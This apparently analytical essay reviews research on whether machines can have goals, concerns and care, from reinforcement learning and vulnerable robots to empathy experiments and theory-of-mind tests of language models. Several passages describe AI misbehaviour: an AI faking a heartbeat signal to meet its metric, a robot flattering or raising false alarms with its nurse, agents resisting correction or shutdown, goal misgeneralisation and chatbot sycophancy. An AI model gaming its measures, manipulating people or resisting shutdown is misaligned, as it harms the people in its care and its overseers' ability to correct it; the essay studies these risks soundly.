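The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in papers of 2022 and 2024 that reinforcement learning can give a system goals. He contrasts it with supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples paired with correct answers. A program that learns to label photographs this way gets better at labeling each one, but its labels don't affect which photograph comes next. A chess program trained by reinforcement learning makes moves that affect the positions it will face, and training strengthens those moves according to their later results. The program can therefore learn to sacrifice a bishop to win ten moves later. Butlin thinks this sensitivity to consequences is enough for a minimal kind of agency, and that systems that use a model of their surroundings to look ahead may even act for reasons.

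On the opposing view, reward only adjusts the program. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that the training procedure uses reward to change a network, and that nothing about this makes the network want reward. An experiment that Lauro Langosco and colleagues published the same year supports him. They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end.

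The agent was evidently not pursuing reward, or even the coin. But it still jumped over obstacles to reach the end of the level, which looks like a goal, though not the one its trainers intended. Butlin and Turner can therefore both be right, because training on reward can produce a system with goals, and those goals need not include reward. The same is true of language models trained on human ratings.

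Having a goal does not by itself show that a machine has interests. A chess program that loses has failed to reach its goal, but it is hard to say how it is worse off. If achieving a goal is good in itself for an agent, the program has a small stake in every game, but if only damage or suffering can make an agent worse off, it has none. Butlin's argument about goals does not establish which view is right.

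Singh and colleagues point out that the part of an animal that learns receives its reward from another part, such as the dopamine system, much as a program receives a number from another piece of code. Coming from inside the animal is therefore not enough to make the reward the animal's own. The difference is that an animal's hunger depends on whether it is running out of something it needs.

### Concerns a program finds in itself

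*Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) argues that a program could acquire concerns by observing its own behaviour. The program starts with no notion of a goal. It records its actions and the states of its world, and works out what each action requires and brings about. It then infers which outcome its behaviour could be aimed at. For example, a program that kept moving block C out of the way and putting block A on block B might conclude that its goal was to have A on B, and that moving C mattered because it could not otherwise have picked up A.

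They call this a "cold" concern, meaning that the program has information that something is important to it but feels nothing. They don't claim to have produced felt concerns. They answer the objection that only living things have motives of their own, since nothing else needs to survive, by saying that a bacterium also just does what its state and the forces acting on it determine.

The reply answers anyone who thinks that a system that follows rules can't have motives, but it doesn't answer Hans Jonas or Ezequiel Di Paolo, whose objection was about precariousness. Botelho and colleagues also allow that a program might see itself as having goals that have no effect on what it does. Similarly, a man may be right to conclude from his bank statements that he cares about wine, but the conclusion isn't what makes him care. Their method might be more useful for understanding others, since a program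 that can infer its own goals from its behaviour could presumably infer somebody else's in the same way. It would be applying a theory, which wouldn't require it to have any concerns.

### Bodies as a record

In *Who cares about a computation?*, the mathematician David Spivak (2026) sets a much higher standard. He says that someone who cares about a thing stays answerable to its actual condition, whatever the measurements show. Suppose a computer has to look after a patient, and success means detecting a heartbeat. The computer could succeed by installing a device that plays the sound of a heartbeat while the patient dies. A person who cared would be horrified and rush to the bedside, because no instruction or measurement fully captures what she is trying to protect.

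Spivak's explanation is that organisms whose feelings misled them, or who could easily switch those feelings off, tended not to survive. Living bodies are left with feelings such as pain and worry, which are hard to silence except by dealing with the problem. He bets that someone will build a machine that cares. To look after its own servers, an AI would have to be bothered when they deteriorated, and repairing them would have to be the easiest way to stop being bothered. He admits he doesn't know how to specify this.

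Ackley and Littman's creatures carried a small record of this kind in their genes, and it seems to have included things the two researchers did not know. *Out of Control* recounts that Ackley edited the genes of some successful creatures so that they could use resources they had neglected. The edited creatures did better individually than any before them, but their populations stayed small, and Ackley doubted they would last more than 300 generations. This is an anecdote, not a controlled test, but it suggests that a designer who writes motives by hand may leave out something that selection would have kept.

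Shielding is a problem for Spivak because it shows that the record can decay wherever selection no longer acts on it. A record of failures is also not enough for care. A manufacturer that drops every thermostat design that fails accumulates a record of what worked, but its thermostats don't care about anything. By Spivak's own definition, Ackley and Littman's creatures didn't care either, because a creature whose evaluation network was wrong never looked into the error. It died, and creatures with better networks replaced it.

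### What evolution adds to reward

Reward alone can produce two of the four marks of a concern. Training by reward changes what an agent notices and does, and the resulting disposition lasts as long as the agent's network does. Evolution also lets agents inherit dispositions, though a designer can pass them on by copying a trained network.

Evolution does more to meet the requirement that the aim should not be merely a means. Toda's fungus eater ate so that it could mine, which was the job he had given it. Ackley and Littman gave their creatures no job, so eating was not merely a means to doing one. Singh and colleagues' agent is a less clear case because the researchers chose what counted as fitness, but once the agent had its aversion to thirst, the aversion did not depend on that choice.

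The largest difference between these systems is whether anything can go better or worse for them. If a programmer reversed the sign of an ordinary agent's reward, the agent would learn to avoid food as readily as it had learned to seek it, and would come to no harm. A creature in Ackley and Littman's world would probably starve if its evaluation were reversed. Its likes and dislikes, unlike Kismet's, were therefore tied to its own survival.

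An enactivist would answer that the designer still chose, but chose the rules of the world instead of the creature's needs. The creature died because a line of code removed it when its energy reached zero. The computer could have kept it with almost no extra work, whereas a starving bacterium falls apart without anybody's instructions. Selection also favours whatever leaves more descendants, which need not be good for the individual, as Ackley's edited creatures seem to show from the other direction. On this mark the evolved creatures earn a "perhaps", and the case for them is somewhat stronger than the case for Walter's tortoise.

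None of this made the agents understand anyone. Ackley and Littman's creatures perceived one another only as objects at a certain distance. Wang and colleagues' players had motives that took account of others, but they received the others' results as numbers and never had to work out what anybody wanted. They were roughly the reverse of the prisoners who could say what a cartoon figure saw but took no notice of it unless asked. Evolution would favour understanding as well only if the agents did better by finding out what others wanted and were not given that information.

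## Vulnerable machines and care for others, 2019 to 2026

The creatures in Ackley and Littman's world died by a rule in the code, and Kismet lost nothing when people ignored it. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that the physical world could damage. They complained that AI researchers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals these are. They thought an intelligent agent should aim to preserve itself, and that a machine with this aim might, under certain conditions, come to care about what it does.

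### Bodies that can break

Engineers usually make robots robust by making them harder to damage. Man and Damasio wanted to begin instead "by, paradoxically, introducing vulnerability", and to give the robot a soft body. Harrison, Rorot and Laukaityte (2022) quote that phrase with approval in *Mind the matter*. A metal robot doesn't need information about a paper cut, but as Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains, a robot with sensors in a soft skin could detect a cut that threatened the parts underneath and start a repair. Man and Damasio drew on research into electronic skins that locate damage and materials that heal themselves.

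They also drew on neural networks that combine data from several senses. Such a network can learn which lip movements go with which sounds, and they thought it could also learn which events outside the robot go with which changes inside it. A robot that had torn its skin on gravel a few times might slow down at the sight of gravel, although no designer had programmed it to.

Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, supports the proposal with the example of a machine that recognises threatening dogs 99% of the time but does nothing to avoid being bitten. He thinks the machine lacks something central to intelligence. He may be right, but it still recognises threatening dogs very well, so the example does not support the performance claim, at least for recognition tasks.

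A soft robot meets the first mark of a concern better than Kismet did, because torn skin leaves it in worse condition regardless of its program. But enactivists require precariousness, and a soft robot can last for years on a shelf without doing anything. Harrison and colleagues accept that something not made of carbon could count as alive, but they require materials that stay organised only through a constant turnover of energy. Sims similarly requires a system to take in energy and use it to maintain itself.

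Damasio has since patented his idea. USC Dornsife's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* (2026) explains that a program could treat certain internal variables as its "integrity" or "health" and try to keep them in balance. Undesired actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. This version lacks much of what was new in 2019, because telling a lie doesn't tear a robot's skin or overheat its processor. Somebody would have to write a rule that lying lowers the robot's "health", which would make "health" another name for reward.

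### From vulnerability to empathy

Man and Damasio expected readers to worry about robots that protect themselves. Science News quotes them as answering that such a robot would not be dangerous if, for example, it could also know about the feelings of others. They summed this up in two rules for robots, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy", and added that an "obligatory link" between the robot's feelings and other people's would make it behave ethically. The studies of psychopathy show that knowing about other people's feelings is different from having one's own feelings linked to them.

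Four years later, Man and Damasio gave this difference more weight in *Preventing antisocial robots*, written with Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023). They argued that research on artificial empathy had concentrated on recognising emotions and performing suitable responses. They thought this research encouraged sociopathic behaviour because it overlooked affect, and they called for AI that is both artificially vulnerable and fully empathic. Damasio told USC Dornsife that an empathic AI would have to plan and behave as if harm to others were happening to itself.

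The comparison with psychopathy supports the worry about how machines might behave. It gives less support to the idea that vulnerability is the remedy, since people with psychopathy are vulnerable too. The proposal therefore depends mostly on a link between a machine's own condition and other people's, and something has to produce that link.

### Learning from a caregiver

One possible source of care for others is dependence on them. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Cameron Buckner (2023) looks to earlier philosophers for mental faculties that engineers might add to neural networks, and he turns to Smith and de Grouchy for empathy. As Rushing and Herrmann (2025) summarise it in their review, he suggests that moral sentiments grow out of a young child's dependence on its caregivers, as in de Grouchy's account of the infant and the nurse, and that developers should give AI systems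 sentiments with a similar basis. *Human infants are coupled in dependency with their caregivers*, a reader's notes on Buckner's book, adds that the infant can also change the caregiver's feelings by communicating.

Rushing and Herrmann object that the suggestion needs more detail before an engineer could use it. Reinforcement learning is one way to supply that detail. Suppose a robot can't recharge itself and relies on a nurse, who attends to it sooner when she is rested and cheerful. The robot would learn that her smile usually comes before a recharge, so her smile would acquire value for it. If she needed quiet when tired and an apology when annoyed, the robot would also benefit from learning to tell tiredness from annoyance. Neither Kismet nor the players that Jane Wang and colleagues trained had such a reason to find out what others felt. Buckner's proposal therefore bears more directly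 on understanding than the other proposals to make machines vulnerable.

It is less clear that the robot would come to care about the nurse. Because it depends on her to charge its battery, it would benefit from whatever gets her to do so, which might include flattery or false alarms. It could become very good at reading her and still value her only as a means of getting charged.

Some writers think that care would follow almost automatically. *Against empathy-by-default*, a post that disputes this view, describes the proposed mechanism. The brain learns a general model of the world, and a second model learns to predict reward from the first. Being hurt and seeing someone hurt give the second model partly similar inputs, so it responds to both, and the result is empathy. An obvious difficulty is that the agent keeps learning. After watching others eat a hundred times without becoming less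 hungry, it should learn to tell their meals from its own.

The infant's case is more promising because an infant really is worse off when its caregiver is ill. Experience therefore confirms the link, but only while the infant depends on the caregiver. Even those who expect empathy by default accept that evolution has often narrowed it to exclude rivals and outsiders.

### An experiment on helping

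In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) programmed a link between agents' homeostatic states and also tested whether agents would help each other without it. They took the idea from Frans de Waal's experiments with brown capuchin monkeys, in which a monkey with food shared it through a mesh with a neighbour that had none.

In the first of their three simulated environments, only one agent, the giver, can act. At each step it either eats or passes food to its partner. Each agent's energy is high or low. High energy becomes low with a probability of 0.1 per step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. An episode ends when either agent's energy has been low for 10 steps, or after 2,000 steps.

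The giver's reward is the fall in its drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the giver, which differed in whether it could observe its partner's energy and whether its own drive included half of its partner's:

drive = giver's drive + 0.5 × partner's drive.

| Version | Observes the partner's energy? | Partner's drive counts? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
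| None | No | No | Rarely passes food, and episodes stay short |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Much the same |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passes food often, needed or not, and episodes become long |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passes food mainly when the partner is low, and episodes become long |

Only a coupled giver gains by feeding a hungry partner. In this environment an agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Passing food gives a well-fed agent a one-in-ten chance of becoming hungry, which raises its drive by about 0.29 on average. An uncoupled giver gets nothing in return, even if it can see that its partner is starving. A coupled giver that feeds a hungry partner lowers its own drive by half the difference between the two levels, or about 1.47.

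The second environment is a row of five positions. The partner is stuck at the left end and the food is at the right, so the giver has to carry food across and hand it over. Energy is now continuous, with a set point of 0. It falls by 0.003 per step, a meal adds 0.1, and the episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. An unfed partner that starts at the set point therefore lasts about 333 steps.

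In the third environment, both agents move around a two-dimensional field and can eat, carry or share food. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can no longer move. Occasional accidents also drop an agent's energy straight to −0.7. From there, the episode ends in about 300 steps unless the other agent brings it food.

In both settings, agents helped their partners only when they were coupled. Uncoupled agents did not help even when they could observe each other's energy, and their episodes stayed short. In one sequence from the field, a coupled agent collected food, carried it to its immobilised partner and got the partner moving again. In the row of five positions, a giver that was coupled but could not observe its partner fed it at many different energy levels.

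### What the agents did not have to do

Yoshida and Man measured helping, not understanding. They call observing the partner's energy "cognitive empathy", but the agent received this energy as a number, as if the employee whose mistake the manager read aloud had worn a badge showing how humiliated she felt. The experiment did not test whether coupling would help an agent work out someone's condition from their face or words, which Yoshida and Man suggest as a next step.

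The experiment does fit the weaker version of the performance claim, that an agent without the relevant concern may have information about others but not use it. The "cognitive" giver had the information it needed but let its partner starve. The "affective" giver helped, but wastefully, because it didn't know when its partner needed help.

The way the agents were rewarded also limits what the result shows. An episode ended when either agent failed, but the agents were rewarded only for lowering their drive, and Yoshida and Man describe no separate penalty for dying. A well-fed giver can hardly lower its drive any further, so it collects about as much reward in a short episode as in a long one. An uncoupled giver therefore gained almost nothing by keeping its partner alive, even though its own survival depended on it. If the giver had also been rewarded for each further step of life, seeing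 its partner's energy might have been enough to make it share.

The designers also chose the coupling. With a weight of −0.5 instead of 0.5, the same formula would produce an agent that gained from its partner's hunger. The experiment therefore gives the supply claim only limited support, because it shows that a designer can give an agent a motive that includes another agent, but not how a machine could acquire one by itself.

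### How much a partner has to count

A simplified case, not from the experiment, shows how the weight affects the decision. Suppose each agent has a set point of 10 and a drive equal to the squared distance from it. The giver is at 9, its partner is at 4, and the giver can give 2 units of energy.

- The giver goes from 9 to 7, so its own drive rises from 1 to 9, an increase of 8.
- The partner goes from 4 to 6, so its drive falls from 36 to 16, a decrease of 20.

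Giving is worthwhile if the weight on the partner's relief, multiplied by 20, is more than 8, so the weight must be above 0.4. The giver shares at Yoshida and Man's weight of 0.5 but not at 0.3.

A second gift would take the giver from 7 to 5 and the partner from 6 to 8. The giver's drive would rise by 16 and the partner's would fall by 12, so at a weight of 0.5 the giver stops after one gift. If the giver had started at 6, even the first gift would have raised its drive by 20, and it would have shared only if its partner's relief counted for more than its own. With this kind of drive, an agent becomes less willing to give as its own need grows.

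The formula also leaves out the option people have of leaving the room when another person's pain distresses them. Yoshida and Man's agents had no such option, because the coupling gave them their partner's true condition wherever the partner was. A robot that learned of people's distress through cameras and microphones could lower its own distress by looking away.

### From mortality to care

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, with Damasio again among them, argue that care might develop without anyone writing it in. Their argument has five steps:

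1. An agent with a body is part of the world, so events can damage its senses, its limbs and even the process by which it chooses actions.
2. Some damage is irreversible, and the agent drifts towards a state from which it can do nothing more unless it keeps acting.
3. To last as long as possible in an unpredictable world, it should keep many future options open.
4. Other agents can enlarge or reduce those options, so it needs good models of them.
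5. When its own options depend on theirs, protecting their ability to act becomes worthwhile.

They call control over future options "empowerment". In the simplest case, where the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations an agent can bring about in a given time. A robot that can bring about eight situations has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If it breaks a leg and can bring about only two, it has 1 bit. A dead robot can't change its situation, so only one is possible and it has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

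Suppose the robot works with a woman who can open a door too heavy for it, and her help lets it reach 16 situations instead of eight. Her help is worth one bit to the robot, so it has a reason to keep her healthy.

The fourth step is relevant to the performance claim because an agent whose survival depends on others has a reason to learn what they want and what they will do. But the agent has the same reason to learn about enemies as about friends, just as a burglar has reason to learn a householder's habits. A developer could also train a machine to model people without putting the machine's survival at risk.

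Christov-Moore and colleagues cite two kinds of simulation in support. In one, an agent that seeks the greatest variety of future actions and states shares a space with a pet, and gives up some of its own freedom to let the pet move more. The researchers did not give the agent an explicit aim of helping, but it helped only when they included the pet's states in its representation. The pet's movements then presumably counted towards the variety the agent was seeking.

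Christov-Moore and colleagues call the other simulation, by Yoshida and Man, the most directly relevant to care, but its results fit poorly with their argument. They want care to grow out of an agent's effort to maintain itself, but in Yoshida and Man's environments, agents that maintained only themselves did not help others. Christov-Moore and colleagues could fairly answer that those agents did not look far enough ahead or have enough to gain by surviving, but their own account of how mortality leads to care would still lack a direct test.

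### When the other is no longer useful

In the fifth step, the other agent's ability to act is valuable as a means. If an engineer fits the robot with an arm that opens the door, the woman's help is worth zero bits, and if she also takes up the robot's time, it may have more options without her. Christov-Moore and colleagues want caring machines for eldercare, among other uses, but a dying patient may never again be able to do anything for a robot.

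Another of their arguments might help. An agent with imperfect control over its own body has no sharp boundary between itself and the rest of the world, and it may come to treat others as part of itself. But it would do this only with others whose behaviour is reliable, coordinated with its own and tied to its own future. A patient with dementia may not meet any of these conditions, so the people who most need care would be the first to be excluded.

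Whether instrumental care outlasts its usefulness depends on how the machine stores it. A machine that recalculates each person's value from its future options will stop caring as soon as the result changes. A machine that has learned from experience to value the woman's company may keep valuing it for a while, much as de Grouchy thought habit sustains attachment, but the value should fade if the machine keeps learning. If her welfare is part of the machine's reward, the care can last, like the aversion to thirst in Singh and colleagues' agent.

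This difficulty grows as machines become more capable and need people less. Care based on people's usefulness to the machine would then be weakest where people most depended on that care.

### Maternal instincts

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said that developers should try to give AI systems something like maternal instincts. He wanted the systems to care about people even after they became more powerful than people. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He admitted that he did not know how to give AI systems such instincts.

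Hinton reverses Buckner's proposal by making the machine the mother and people the infant. A mother doesn't look after a newborn to gain more options for herself, so maternal care would pass the test that care based on empowerment fails. Natural selection favoured parents whose offspring survived, and it built concern for the child into what parents want, much as Yoshida and Man built in the coupling. The mother's own vulnerability isn't the main source of her care. Parental care has drawbacks as a model, though, because parents favour their own children over other people's and often overrule a child for its own good.

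The philosopher Paul Thagard replied that human maternal care depends on biological mechanisms that computers lack. This is a good reason to doubt that developers could copy a mother's care directly. It doesn't rule out another mechanism with the same effect on behaviour, since Yoshida and Man's agents fed one another without hormones. Thagard could fairly object that feeding someone is not the same as caring about them. If caring requires feeling, whether a machine can care depends on whether it can feel anything without a biological body.

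### An agent with three needs

In September 2026, a group led by the neuropsychologist Mark Solms argued that things might matter to a machine. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that has to meet three competing needs in a simple virtual environment to "survive". The group says the program has what Haugeland found missing in computers, because a wrong inference about how to meet its needs takes it closer to its own end.

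The program does not add its needs together as Keramati and Gutkin's formula does. Solms and colleagues point out that someone in a burning building who is both overheating and short of air can't make up for a lack of oxygen by cooling down, so a total would be misleading. The program proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It estimates the state of each need from limited signals, because it has no direct access to its simulated body.
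2. It gives priority to one need, taking into account the other needs and the opportunities nearby.
3. It chooses a plan for meeting that need and keeps track of how confident it is that the plan is working.
4. It changes the plan when the results differ from what it expected, and deals with the other needs by fixed routines.

This partly answers Dreyfus's complaint that a program checks its objectives only at intervals, because the leading need continually affects what the program looks for.

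Solms and colleagues then ask how anyone could tell whether their program feels. In an informal vote at a 2024 meeting in Kathmandu, researchers on animal consciousness chose the test they found most convincing, which was whether an animal returns to a place where it once received a drug that is pleasant but not nourishing. Zebrafish do this with cocaine. Solms and colleagues predict that their program would similarly return to a place whose signals used to mean that a need was about to be met. They report no run in which it did so, and they don't think passing the test would prove that it feels, because a machine with a faulty sensor and no feelings could also pass.

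Solms and colleagues instead base their inference on the program's mechanism. The program can be wrong about its own condition, it has a point of view from which things are good or bad, and its uncertainty about its needs drives what it does. They hold that a feeling just is a state with these properties, and that one can therefore reasonably infer that the program has feelings.

Someone who doubts Solms and colleagues' definition of feeling has little reason to accept their conclusion. The program's stake in survival is also open to an old objection, that a user can undo its death, as a user could with ACRES. Its body exists only in a simulator, and Solms and colleagues note that the program runs the same way each time somebody starts it. The program has no companions, and Solms and colleagues do not claim that it understands anybody. Their paper matters to the constitutive claim only indirectly.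 If they were right, a machine could have feelings of its own to draw on, but it would still have to learn that others have feelings too.

### Machines that put themselves first

A machine with something to lose may harm people to protect itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues admit that an agent motivated to persist might resist being corrected or switched off. But they argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares people's priorities.

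The first part of the answer is somewhat persuasive, because an agent doesn't need a fragile body to resist being switched off. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, in a paper that Man and Damasio cite, that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep itself running, since it can't achieve the goal otherwise. But an agent that preserves itself only as a means to a goal would give up its life if that served the goal better, as Toda's fungus eater would have done for enough uranium. A machine that valued survival for its own sake would try to survive even when dying served its other aims, and Man and Damasio's proposal makes self-preservation the basis of all the machine's other aims.

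The second part is weaker because having the same priorities can cause conflict, as it does for two people in a lifeboat with one day's water. A robot and a hospital might similarly compete for electricity during a power cut. In the simplified case, a giver at energy level 6 kept its energy even though its partner was worse off, and only a weight above 1 would have made it share at that level.

Raising the weight creates the opposite problem when there are many people to care for. Suppose a nursing robot at 9 is coupled to 30 patients, each at 4, with a weight of 0.5. The patients add 30 × 0.5 × 36 = 540 to its drive, while its own condition adds 1. It would put off its own maintenance until it broke down. Human carers burn out in a similar way. A designer would have to find a weight that avoided both failures in conditions nobody had foreseen.

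### Machines that might suffer

If vulnerability gave machines feelings, some of them would be bad. Chella (2023), in *Artificial consciousness*, reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a moratorium on research into artificial consciousness until 2050, because a conscious machine might be able to suffer. This objection applies especially to Solms and colleagues, who write that their program registers the approach of its own end as distress. If they are right, anyone who runs the program to see how it fails may be hurting it, and could do the same to a thousand copies.

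Minoru Asada has built a model of the nervous system for pain into a robot, together with a simulated mirroring system meant to let it catch the feelings of others. If such a robot really felt pain, its empathy would add to the suffering, because a patient's bad night would make the robot suffer too.

Metzinger and others have discussed whether a machine could be conscious without suffering much, perhaps in a calm like the one Buddhists seek through meditation. That might spare the machine, but if David Spivak is right that care depends on worries that are hard to silence, it would defeat the purpose of making the machine vulnerable, because a machine that could stay calm through every alarm might let a patient die.

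De Grouchy's surgeon wants to save the patient but feels little of the pain. A machine modelled on him would avoid much of the suffering. It would need a lasting aim that concerned the patient and enough knowledge to pursue it, but it is not obvious that it would also need a body that could be hurt.

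## How well language models understand people, 2023 to 2026

The chatbots of the early 2020s had no needs and nothing to lose, and some blundered badly in conversation, calling a reporter ugly or declaring love for strangers. *AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms* (2023) explained these blunders by saying that chatbots "don't care". Browning, who works on the philosophy of AI, wrote it with LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

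They pointed out that people rarely say the wrong thing, even though there are far more wrong things to say than right ones. They attributed this to people punishing one another for such mistakes, by gossiping or refusing a second date. Children learn to feel shame when someone catches them lying and disgust at an offensive remark. Adults then use these feelings to predict how others will take what they say, for instance whether a risky joke will amuse people or end the speaker's career. A chatbot roughly follows social norms, but nothing binds it to them because it has no reputation to defend and feels no shame.

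This claim is about performance, and it leads to two predictions. Chatbots should keep making mistakes, because programmers can correct only the ones they have already seen. Chatbots should also be bad at predicting people's reactions, because they lack the feelings that people use to do so.

Developers have since made the outbursts of 2023 much rarer in ordinary use, partly by training models on people's ratings of their replies. This works a little like social punishment, since it makes an offending reply less likely next time, but it doesn't require the model to feel ashamed. Such training can also make a model flatter users too much, which is why OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. Browning and LeCun had already described something similar. They wrote that a chatbot might apologise for a correct answer if a user called it wrong, and took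 this as a sign that it didn't understand what an apology was for. But people who worry too much about others' opinions do the same, so it is poor evidence that a speaker doesn't care enough.

The second prediction is easier to test, and researchers have tested it, or something close to it, in many ways.

### Stories about what people believe

Most early tests used variations on the story of Sally and her marble. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews the results. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people on stories about false beliefs and did better than people on irony and other non-literal remarks. But the stories came from earlier publications, and GPT-4 had probably seen many of them in training. To avoid this problem, Michal Kosinski used 40 new stories written by an assistant who did not know his hypothesis. GPT-4 did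 about as well on them as six-year-old children do.

Tomer Ullman raised a more serious doubt in 2023. In a standard story, a woman finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5, an earlier model, often still answered that she believed it contained chocolate. It seemed to have learned how such stories usually end rather than how people form beliefs. In 2025, however, Pi and colleagues found that many such errors disappeared when the story stated that a person can see inside a transparent bag. The models had often failed to work out what she could see, which is different from being unable to represent what she believed.

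Newer models make few mistakes on the ordinary stories. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, which all write out their reasoning before they answer. All four scored perfectly on stories about lies, pretence, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings, and almost perfectly on those about sarcasm and double bluff. The study used only a few stories of each kind, so small differences between the models mean little, and it had no human comparison group of its own.

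De Haan and colleagues also wrote new stories along Ullman's lines, and almost every model failed on two types. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase in the same room. The flower is apparently in plain view, so Adu should see it when he comes back. Claude answered that he would look on the chest, and in its written reasoning it called the story a classic false-belief task. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they can't picture the room. Claude's remark suggests that a familiar pattern also misled it. Neither explanation depends on whether Claude cares about Adu.

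Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, replaced the stories with a game for two copies of the same model. Each copy plays someone with a profession, and both must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one is a baker and the other a gardener, and the words are "oven", "spade", "herbs" and "music". The best choice depends on what each player knows:

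- If each knows the other's profession, both should choose "herbs", which suits both of them.
- If the baker knows about the gardener but the gardener doesn't know about the baker, both should choose "spade". The gardener has no reason to think of baking, and the baker should realise this.
- If neither knows the other's profession, both should choose "music", a common word that has nothing to do with either.

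Rocca and colleagues ran 90 games with each of 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in 2026, chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two situations. Most of the others, which were much smaller, chose it 20 to 30% of the time in the second. In the third situation, even Gemini had trouble unless the researchers told it to think about what the other player knew.

Two features of the experiment make the results harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the word lists, which may have given it an advantage, and Rocca and colleagues report no human scores. Two people who knew nothing about each other might not both settle on "music".

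The most common mistake in the third situation was for at least one player to choose a word from its own profession. Simulation theorists expect people to make this mistake, but a machine with no preferences can make it too. A model that has only just received a profession in its instructions can still respond as if its information were common knowledge, so egocentric mistakes don't require an ego in Haugeland's sense.

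### Using a belief that one can state

The study of psychopathic prisoners suggested testing whether machines take account of what somebody thinks, not only whether they can report it. *SimpleToM* (2024) did this with short everyday stories. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the till, but the chips inside are mouldy. Most models could say that Mary doesn't know about the mould. They were much worse at predicting that she would therefore pay for the can, and at judging that paying was reasonable.

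*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) defines the gap as

gap = accuracy in identifying mental states − accuracy in using them.

A model that identifies 95% of mental states and uses 55% correctly has a gap of 40 percentage points. The paper warns that a gap near zero isn't necessarily good, because a model may be equally bad at identifying mental states and using them.

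In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could produce beliefs as well as predict them. They told each model what the characters in a simulated building should believe, and the model had to bring this about by moving people and objects. For example, to make Olivia believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is really in the lobby, a model could let her see it in the kitchen, send her out, and then move it to the lobby. For comparison, they also gave the models finished stories with the same outcomes and asked who believed what. The table gives the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, with percentages calculated from the reported numbers of passes.

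| Model | Answers every question correctly | Brings about the beliefs | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% | 50.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% | 44.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% | −2.7 |

GPT-5 was slightly worse than the other three models at answering questions but far better at acting, and the gap between the two had disappeared. It was also the only model to do better than the 40 human participants, whose success rate was between Claude Sonnet 4.5's and GPT-5's. Unlike the models, the participants used a click-and-drag interface, and they had first passed two simple screening tasks. Their results varied less than GPT-5's when the setting of the same problems changed from a hospital to a hotel or a wedding. Slater and colleagues suggest that the models may rely more than people do on associations between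 words.

The results in *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) were much less encouraging. The researchers placed two or more copies of a model in a simulated house, where each copy could enter only some of the rooms, knew things the others didn't and could send only a few messages. They first checked that the models could complete each task when every copy knew everything, so failures would not be due to trouble moving around or handling objects. On the hard half of the tasks, none of the seven models, which included GPT-5.4, completed any task in all three attempts. On average, they correctly answered 45.0% of the questions about what the other copies knew.

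That comparison exaggerates the gap, because it sets success on all three attempts against the average for a single attempt. In single attempts, the models completed an average of about 5% of the hard tasks, which is still far below 45%. But Juneja and colleagues had a program write the hard tasks from examples, most of which were tasks that current models had failed. The program used a somewhat smaller share of such examples for the standard tasks. The seven models completed an average of about 19% of the standard tasks and answered about 19% of the questions correctly, so there was no gap on average. Gemini-Flash completed 42.5% of the tasks but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly. The hard tasks therefore show that there are situations in which models say what others know but fail to act on it, though not how common those situations are. Juneja and colleagues report no human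 scores in their main results.

The examples of failure are more informative than the averages. In one task, an agent knew which cabinet its partners needed, but told them only after they had put the object on the wrong one. In another, an agent repeatedly asked a partner to do something in a room the partner couldn't enter. Of 40 failures that the researchers examined by hand, 37 were breakdowns of this sort. A colleague who behaved like this might not care whether the others succeeded, or he might be busy and have lost track of who knew what. The second explanation fits the models at least as well.

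### Working out what someone wants

If understanding other people's desires requires having desires of one's own, models should be worse at understanding people's desires than their beliefs. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern of this kind.

In one study, GPT-4o had to predict whether a man called Jason would open a box of fruit next to him or a basket of fruit about 50 steps away, given which fruits he liked and what he believed was in each container. Its answers to all 243 versions agreed fairly well with a rule-based model of human judgement, but the task is easy, because the right answer is the nearby box 85% of the time.

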